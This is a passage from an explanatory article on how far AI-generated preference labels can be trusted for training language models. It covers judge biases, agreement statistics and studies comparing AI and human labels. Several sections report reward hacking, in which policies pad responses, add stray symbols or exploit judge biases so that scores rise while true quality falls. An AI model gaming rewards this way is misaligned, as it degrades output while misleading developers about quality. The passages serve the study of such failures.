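# How far AI-generated preference labels can be trusted, and whether they stay reliable as models improve

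## How an AI preference label is made and used in training

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on many of these labels because most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check a response against. For example, nobody knows how to write a program that distinguishes a good condolence letter from a bad one, but almost anyone can read two letters and pick the better one. Paid workers made these comparisons at first, and language models now make many of them. An AI judge is a language model that a developer uses to compare or score a model's responses, and its labels are worth training on only if they are mostly right.

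Preference labels matter because they are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which rates the quality of any response with a single number. The first model, now called the policy, then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training with AI feedback, often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), works the same way, except that an AI judge provides the preferences or scores.

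The most obvious reason for the switch is cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, that comparing two summaries cost about 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a commercial labelling service, at 2023 prices. Lambert estimates that, by 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. These are rough figures for different tasks, but they suggest that the gap has grown from about elevenfold to a hundredfold or more.

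Developers also use AI judges because they are fast. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that human annotation is slow and that annotators disagree with one another, which hurts most when a developer needs verdicts continuously during training. Some developers also hope that a judge that improves along with other models might go on supervising them after people no longer can. People can choose between two condolence letters, but they do much worse with two long proofs or two large pieces of code. This is the shakiest of the reasons, because a judge's accuracy on questions that people cannot check is, almost by definition, hard to measure, while anyone can measure its price and speed.

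### One label, step by step

Lee and colleagues, for example, used PaLM 2, a family of Google models, to compare summaries of Reddit posts, with no special training for the job. The prompt opens with instructions. The short version tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and should output 1 or 2 to show which summary is better. The longer version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as a manual for human raters would. One or more worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the post, the two numbered summaries and a closing line, "Preferred Summary=", after which the model supplies the next word.

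The developer defines "better" in the judge's instructions. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early method for training harmless models, the judge uses a written list of principles to pick the more harmless response, as Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution*.

A developer can have the judge reason in writing before it chooses, which takes two calls to the model. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better, and the model writes a short rationale, averaging 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) in this study. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the rationale and the usual closing line. The rationale may be wrong. In one published example, the judge marked a summary down for a claim it did not contain, that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college.

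A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lee and colleagues took only the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. For example, if the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, rescaling turns these into 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.8 is a soft label, a probability that the first response is better. A hard label records only which response is preferred, not how strongly, so the 0.8 becomes 1.

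One call is not enough because judges have position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. A second call presents the two responses in the opposite order, and the two results are averaged. If response A gets 0.8 when it appears first and 0.6 when it appears second, its label is 0.7. In this example, the judge prefers A in both orders, but slightly more when A comes first.

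If a judge always gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, response A gets 0.9 in the first order and 0.1 in the second, for an average of 0.5. That label carries no information about which response is better. A judge that compared the responses carefully and scored them as equal would produce the same label, so telling the two cases apart requires keeping the two original numbers.

If being first adds a constant amount to the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), averaging the two orders never reverses the judge's unbiased choice. The bias can only move the averaged label closer to 0.5. In the first example, the unbiased label would have been 0.71, close to the average of 0.7. If the size of the bias differs between the two orders, averaging is no longer guaranteed to preserve the choice.

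Lee and colleagues measured position bias by counting the pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 model did this on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, and the two smaller ones chose the summary shown second. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, a developer cannot correct for it with one fixed adjustment and has to run the judge on each pair in both orders.

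Lambert notes that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning and then state a choice, so many no longer work from token probabilities. With the prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, the judge writes a short comparison and then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses, but the judge may still be influenced by the order, so swapping the responses remains useful. A stated choice is a hard label, so a developer who wants a probability has to sample several verdicts and count them.

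### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into one score. To connect scores with preferences, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

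Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's probabilities fit the labels badly. For a hard label in favour of A the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

and for a soft label *p*, the judge's probability that A is better, it is the cross-entropy

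$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The second formula reduces to the first when *p* = 1. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score moves further ahead, even if the judge found the choice close. The soft loss is lowest when the reward model's probability equals the label, so it discourages the reward model from being more confident than the judge. For a label of 0.7, that minimum is at a gap of about 0.85. If the reward model puts A ahead by 3 points, the hard loss is only 0.05, but the soft loss is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would be if the two responses had equal scores.

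Training on a label of 0.5 pushes the two responses' scores together. That is right if the responses are equally good, but not if the judge merely picked whichever response came first both times. Discarding pairs on which the judge contradicts itself avoids this problem but leaves less training data.

Once the reward model exists, it scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

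$$(1-\beta)\,r - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β was 0.05. The penalty is there to stop the policy from drifting into poor or unnatural text that happens to score well. It does not always suffice. The trained policies in this study often ended their summaries with stray full stops and other symbols, possibly because the reward models favoured them, and the team stripped these out before showing the summaries to human raters.

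### Scoring without a reward model

A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less dependable. Developers can periodically collect new labels and retrain the reward model, which takes time, or they can drop the reward model and have the judge score each response directly during training.

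Lee and colleagues also tried this direct scoring. They prompted the judge for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), then averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, probabilities of 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 give 7.1. They rescaled this average to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

In direct scoring, the judge sees only one response at a time, so the position bias described above cannot arise. But the judge has no other response to compare it with, so it must apply the same standard for a 7 across thousands of prompts. It must also read every response the policy produces during training. In the older arrangement, the judge labels each pair once and a small reward model scores the responses during training, so even a very large judge may be practical.

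### Grading against a rubric

A judge asked for one overall score has to decide which qualities count and how much. A rubric reduces how much the judge has to decide by giving it a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, to check the response against. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's criteria are close to mechanical, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts and whether each comes from a different culture and period. Others, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity, are as much a matter of taste as an overall score.

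*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes how the grades become a reward. The judge reads the question, the response and a single criterion, and answers yes, part or no. A program then takes the weighted average of the answers, counting yes as 1, part as 0.5 and no as 0. If a criterion of weight 5 gets a yes, one of weight 3 gets a part and one of weight 2 gets a no, the response earns 6.5 points out of 10, a reward of 0.65.

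Rubrics suit open-ended tasks because, as *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes, these tasks have no automatic check of overall quality, several requirements to meet at once and many acceptable answers. Rubrics are also cheap to apply. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, where the judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps.

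Rubric grading still relies on AI judgment, because a language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and very often a language model wrote the criteria too. Tian and colleagues note that as training proceeds, the policy comes to satisfy some criteria every time, so those criteria no longer separate better responses from worse ones. The more serious worry is that the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores too generously. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training can amplify even small systematic biases in a judge's scores.

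### What developers use now

The Chinese company DeepSeek has publicly gone furthest in using AI judgments for training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks a program cannot check, the company replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and a judge that reasons before it scores. The policy being trained is also the judge, and training improves it at both writing and grading responses. People still supply a small and varied set of annotations.

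Other developers have kept more people involved. According to Lambert, NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron models on a mixture of purchased human preferences and AI feedback. Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI started the wider use of AI feedback, and the company still aims its training at the values in a written constitution. But its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

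A rule of thumb from Lambert may explain the mixture. He says human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that show up systematically in the trained model. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human labels as a project grows.

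## What a label is checked against

A judge described as "85% accurate" may have been scored on agreement or on correctness. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that human raters picked. Correctness is the share on which it picks the response shown to be right by a check that doesn't depend on taste, such as running a program. Only agreement can be measured for condolence letters, but both can be measured for maths problems, and the two scores can differ.

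In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared a range of AI judges with both human ratings and objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, agreed with MT-Bench's human raters on 84% of pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 85%, so the two look about equally good by that measure. But on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct, Gemini picked the correct response 96% of the time and Llama only 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

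### The MT-Bench study

The best-known evidence for AI judges is an agreement figure from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, covering eight categories such as writing, maths and the humanities, with ten questions in each. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times; otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

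On the first question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Results for the follow-up questions were similar. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human preferences about as well as people match one another's.

The 85% agreement rate depends heavily on which models were compared. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better. The two responses in a training pair often come from the same policy, so they probably resemble the close pairs more than a pair from GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B.

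GPT-4 also did much worse when there was a right answer to check. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295, the wrong answer one of the chatbots had given. When it was asked the same question without seeing the chatbots' answers, it gave the right total, $280.

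### When the raters disagree

Suppose human raters pick the better response on 80% of pairs. A perfect judge will agree with them on 80% of pairs and lose marks on the other 20% for being right. More generally, if the raters are right with probability *h*, the judge is right with probability *c*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then with two options and no ties

$$\text{agreement} = ch + (1-c)(1-h)$$

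If a judge were right on 80% of pairs, as these raters are, but made its mistakes independently of theirs, it would agree with them on only 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that made all the same mistakes as the raters would agree with them on 100%. Here, any agreement above 80% has to come from repeating the raters' mistakes, so a judge that agrees with them more often can be less accurate.

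Pooling several votes helps a bit. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Pooling doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, for instance by trusting a confident tone.

Pooling also complicates the comparison between judges and people. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat the human figure by siding with the majority. No judge can agree with individual voters more often than the majority verdict does, which in this study was 90% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4's agreement with people was 85%, between the 81% for two people and the 90% maximum.

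A fairer test compares a single rater with the pooled verdict of the others, since the judge is also compared with a pooled verdict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to three sets of software ratings. In one set, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. When rating how well a message explained the reason for the change, GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the pooled rating, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single rater scored 0.78 against the pooled rating of the other five. GPT-4 seems to be ahead if the raters are instead compared with one another, which gives them a score of 0.69. On all three sets, the judge that the original study had found best scored below the fairer human baseline overall.

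Choosing items because the raters disagreed guarantees that the raters will look bad on them, which can also make a judge look better than it is. This may be why judges often look most impressive on the items people dispute most. When He et al. put a held-out human in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to beat the other raters by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that, in tasks such as judging toxicity, helpfulness and factuality, an item can have several correct ratings depending on how the rater reads the instructions. For example, if someone asks how to boil an egg, one rater may take "more helpful" to mean a one-line answer and another a full page of advice. The majority vote then records the more common reading, and a judge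 that used the other one is marked wrong even though its rating was also correct.

### Correcting for chance and for ties

Two raters who flip coins will agree half the time, so raw agreement makes any judge look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. If the judge and the raters each pick the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

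Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain all of that gap, although they attribute the gap to it. They assume chance agreement is one third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%. With two options, the judge and the raters would both have to favour the same position about 82% of the time to reach that level.

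More likely, the two numbers cover different pairs. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, and the kappa appears to include them. The table shows how much difference this makes in the 2023 study, which reported results both with and without ties. It uses the study's figures for first questions and the chance rates the study gives for random judges, so the last column approximates kappa.

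| Who is compared | Ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 and a person | counted | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two people | left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Two people | counted | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

Counting ties and correcting for chance lowers GPT-4's score from 0.85 to 0.49, very close to what Norman and colleagues found. Counting ties accounts for slightly more than half of that 0.36 drop, whichever step comes first. It accounts for 0.19 if done first and 0.21 if done second, and the chance correction accounts for the remaining 0.17 or 0.15.

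Results on RewardBench, another benchmark that Norman and colleagues used, support the same conclusion. RewardBench has no ties, and their judges averaged 91% agreement on it, with kappas about 10 points lower. Chance correction alone would account for about 9 of those points.

In the table's human rows, two people reach a kappa of only 0.45 with ties counted, so a judge's kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is roughly what another person would get. The judge's kappa is low in large part because people disagree about these answers.

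Kappa also has problems. If a judge and the raters each call 90% of responses harmless, they agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) first used kappa, then switched to Scott's pi, a similar measure, because of theoretical objections to kappa. They had judges mark quiz answers right or wrong against reference answers, a task on which people almost always agree. One small judge, Llama 3 8B, agreed with people more than 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi. Even judges with over 90% agreement sometimes gave a model an overall score more than 10 points from the human score. Chance-corrected figures are imperfect, but a developer would have had more warning from them than from the raw percentages.

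### Repeatability and validity

Some developers check a judge by running it again on the same pairs. This measures repeatability, which is useful but easy to achieve. A judge that always picks the first response will give the same verdicts every time, even though they contain no information about which response is better.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts that still depend on the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges they tested for it. Near-identical reruns were expected because they ran every judge at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks its most probable next word. But when they swapped the order of the responses, Qwen's verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

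Swapping the order of the responses catches a judge that favours one position, but not one that always picks the longer response, because that judge gives the same verdict on every run and in both orders. A valid judge, meaning one that measures what it is supposed to measure, must also change its verdict when the quality of the response changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge whose verdict never changes in this way to a thermometer welded to one reading.

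In one test, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others changed the claim itself, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to saying that the method does so in all basins. Human annotators checked which edits made a claim go too far. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 32% of the edits that mattered. When an edit simply removed a hedge such as "may", they changed their verdict 21% of the time.

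The 32% is partly due to how strict the test was. The judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues turned these into verdicts using cut-offs that kept the stability figure above 90%. Looser cut-offs would have caught more of the real changes but raised more false alarms. Still, a developer who tested only for stability would have seen the 94.5% and missed how few real changes the judges caught.

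The same paper reports that a simple predictor using only the surface form of the two responses reproduced 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge can therefore get a good part of its agreement score there without understanding either response. This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, since better answers may well be longer or tidier.

### The measurement critique

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing that they work. The paper takes its standards from the social sciences, where people have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. A new measure has convergent validity if it correlates with an established one. It has face validity if its results look plausible, which is much weaker evidence that the measure works.

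Their main complaint is that researchers have validated judges mostly by correlation with human scores, which may not be valid themselves. They give the example of SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. Its raters saw five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider the grammar and quality of individual sentences. Later studies used these ratings to validate AI judges but gave the judges different instructions, which makes a high correlation hard to interpret. One study used a scale of 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition, and another asked which summary was more fluent without defining the word.

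The charge that judges only have to look plausible is narrower, since it concerns only the explanations they write for their verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues say that researchers have checked whether these explanations are coherent and stable, but not whether they reflect what produced the verdict. This seems right, and it matters because language models are good at writing fluent explanations. In the bookshop example, GPT-4 set out its working line by line and still endorsed the wrong total.

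When an AI judge and a human rater disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's explanation when they disagreed with its choice. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements counted against GPT-4 were therefore probably human mistakes. But the raters saw an argument for only one side, so the 34% may also include people who gave up a correct vote because the explanation was well written.

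Another reply is that a judge can be useful without being right about every answer. In the quiz study, Mistral 7B, a small model, scored only 0.66 on Scott's pi, yet it ranked nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A judge whose errors are consistent, such as one that is equally strict with every model, can still put the models in the right order. This is a good defence of using judges to compare models, but a weaker one of using them for preference labels. Each label compares two particular responses, and a judge can get many of these comparisons wrong while still ranking the models correctly.

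In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose testing judges without human labels. They had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of responses, with one person seeing each pair in one order and another seeing it in reverse. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge they tested, contradicted itself on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human verdicts came from two different people while the model was compared with itself, but it does show how unreliable a single human label can be.

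Their alternative is to look for contradictions. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever the truth is. The smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make the whole set consistent is therefore a lower limit on the judge's errors. Across 13 models, the measures of inconsistency correlated with error rates on two labeled benchmarks, with coefficients of 0.79 to 0.89.

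That is a strong result for a test that costs less than $7 to run. But a lower limit can be zero. A judge that always picks the longer response would never contradict itself, so it would get a perfect score. Feng and colleagues also needed labelled benchmarks to show that consistency tracks accuracy.

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that AI judges could be valuable if researchers implement them properly. They disagree with defenders of AI judges mostly about how much evidence a developer should want before using them. Where a correct answer exists, the developer can at least measure correctness directly, without having to settle whether the human raters were right.

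## How accurate labels must be to train on

There is no single accuracy threshold above which preference labels are good enough to train on, because the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. A developer can often train on labels that are wrong 30% of the time and lose little if the mistakes are unrelated to any feature of the responses. Labels that are wrong only 10% of the time can do more harm if the mistakes all favour the longer response, because the policy will learn to write longer responses.

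### Random errors

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, and some accident then flips a share *e* of the labels. A label favours A if the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or if the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2, A wins 74% of the labels instead of 90%. That is a smaller majority, but still a majority. Subtracting one half shows why the ranking survives:

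$$e + (1-2e)p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping a random fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the better response's expected lead by 1 − 2*e*, which stays positive as long as *e* is below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

Flipped labels increase the amount of data needed. The sampling error of a lead measured from *n* labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If flips cut the lead to 60% of its size, the sampling error must also fall to 60% for the lead to stand out as clearly as before, which takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong, about 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

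Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound that grows the same way. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a version of DPO adjusted for noisy labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of policy parameters and *n* the number of labels. Keeping this bound fixed as *e* rises again means increasing *n* in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The proof assumes random flips and a simple mathematical form for the policy, so for a large language model it supports the rule of thumb and not the exact numbers.

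This arithmetic is probably the best argument for cheap labels. If an AI label costs a hundredth as much as a human one, a developer can buy 25 times as many labels for a quarter of the price. Even labels from a judge that is wrong 40% of the time would then be a better buy than flawless human labels, if the judge's errors were random.

Flipped labels destroy some information about how much better a response is. Without flips, a response that wins 99% of the time is 4.6 points ahead on the reward model's scale, and one that wins 80% of the time is 1.4 points ahead. With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps become 1.35 and 0.75. The order is still right, but the larger gap is now less than twice the smaller one, when it should be more than three times as large.

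Experiments mostly support the optimistic view. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of random verdict errors in programming, where unit tests can show whether a program is correct. The researchers corrupted the pass-or-fail verdicts at chosen rates and recorded the policy's best average score on the real tests. The score was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs were marked wrong and 5% of wrong ones were marked correct, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%.

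A verdict with both error rates at 50% is no better than a coin flip, so the policy scores roughly 0.781 without any information about correctness. Error rates of 30% remove about a fifth of the gain over that baseline. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and several noisier settings scored slightly above 0.892, so differences of a point or two mean little.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar test with preference labels. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. When the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, quality still grew with the amount of data along the same kind of curve, though the fit was slightly worse. The noise was mild because it mostly flipped the labels of nearly tied pairs, where a wrong label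 does the least harm.

### Systematic errors

A systematic error follows some feature of the responses, such as their length, a confident tone or a resemblance to the judge's own writing. Position bias is systematic for the judge, but if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, position is unrelated to content and the resulting mistakes act as random noise in the policy's training. Shuffling doesn't fix length bias, because a response has the same length in either position.

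Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring A are the true difference in quality plus a bonus for each extra word:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

A reward model trained on these labels learns to score a response as *q* + *b*ℓ, where *q* is quality, ℓ is length in words and *b* is the size of the bias. More labels help it estimate *b* more precisely, but they do not make *b* smaller. If *b* is 0.01, 100 extra words raise the score as much as one point of quality, and a policy can add the words much more easily.

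Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs, but one errs at random and the other errs only when the worse response is longer. They would get the same score on a benchmark. During training, however, the policy starts producing padded responses that are longer and worse, which are the kind the biased judge gets wrong. That judge's accuracy falls as training continues, while the other's stays at 80%.

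Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the harmless case. Suppose the score *s* that a policy trains on is true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed, with the noise averaging zero. The expected true quality of a response with score *s* is then

$$E[X \mid s] = E[X] + (s - E[X])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

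If quality and noise contribute equally to the variance in a score, then on average half of any rise in the score reflects higher quality. Training a model to raise this score is inefficient, but a higher score always means higher quality on average.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, true quality eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising, so independent noise could not be the whole explanation. They mainly blame responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

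Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting known biases in a rubric judge. They can then reproduce the exploitation reliably, observe the judge's score diverging from true quality and identify when this starts. They also examine separately how easily a policy discovers a bias and how much it gains from it, which is useful because a large bias does no damage if the policy never discovers it.

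### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI had already trained a model partly on AI labels, but without comparing them directly with human labels. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared the two on summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation and giving harmless ones, using models that are now several generations old. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each reward model to train PaLM 2 Extra Small, a much smaller model.

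Three people then rated each of about 2,000 sets of responses. For summaries and helpful replies, the policy results in the table show how often people preferred the trained policy to the same small model before reinforcement learning. For harmless replies, they show the share of replies that people rated harmless, which was 64% before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
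|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful replies, and neither figure differs significantly from a tie. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did clearly better.

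The agreement figures look respectable next to the 73% to 77% agreement between people on summaries, but for summaries the team tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident, which are presumably easier. The reward models trained on AI labels were also 2 to 8 points less accurate than those trained on human labels. Some of that gap exists because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, which favored the models trained on them.

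Small changes to the prompt moved agreement by a point or two and did not always raise it. Asking for written reasoning usually helped. Two worked examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other tasks, and agreement on summaries dropped to 69.8% with eight examples. Sampling 16 different rationales and averaging the verdicts also made the judge worse.

Reinforcement learning had lengthened the summaries to about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. The team therefore modeled how the length ratio affected raters' choices and used the model to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The win rates over the baseline fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. For helpful replies, both were 61%. The harmlessness result held up, at 91% for AI labels and 78% for human labels. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences,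 neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once length was taken into account.

The most surprising result is that using a larger judge did not produce a significantly better policy. Agreement on summaries rose from 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. But after the correction for length, policies trained with the smallest and largest judges each beat the baseline 59% of the time. Before the correction, the figures were 68% and 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

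Random error could explain this. The smallest judge had by far the strongest position bias, so many of its mistakes probably had nothing to do with the summaries. If we treat agreement as accuracy, then by the formula above, 92,000 labels (the size of the summary dataset) are worth about 6,000 perfect labels at 62.7% agreement and about 29,000 at 78.0%. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. By this rough estimate, both judges' labels were well above that threshold.

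In another experiment in the same paper, a gap of 2 points in agreement seemed to matter, even though a gap of 15 points had not in the earlier one. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies that differed only in the prompt given to the judge. One prompt gave labels with 76.1% agreement and the other 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement 59% of the time, or about 55% after correction for length.

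Neither result is strong evidence. The recipe with the better prompt was also used in the main comparison, and after correction for length it beat the baseline 63% of the time in one evaluation and 59% in the other. That 4-point gap is as large as the difference between the two prompts' corrected win rates over the baseline. The authors say that comparing two policies is not enough to draw general conclusions.

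In the prompt experiment, the labels with lower agreement produced a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) but a worse policy. A developer choosing between the two reward models by accuracy would therefore have ended up with the worse policy.

The team also found that mixing human and AI labels for summaries did no better than using human labels alone. Training worked better when the judge scored responses directly, without a reward model. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, people preferred the directly scored policy to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

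### Whether the labels deserve the credit

When a policy improves after training on AI labels, the labels may not be the best explanation. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open-source projects used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations that the student model first learned to imitate, then used the stronger GPT-4 to supply the preference labels. The gains might simply have come from bringing in a better model.

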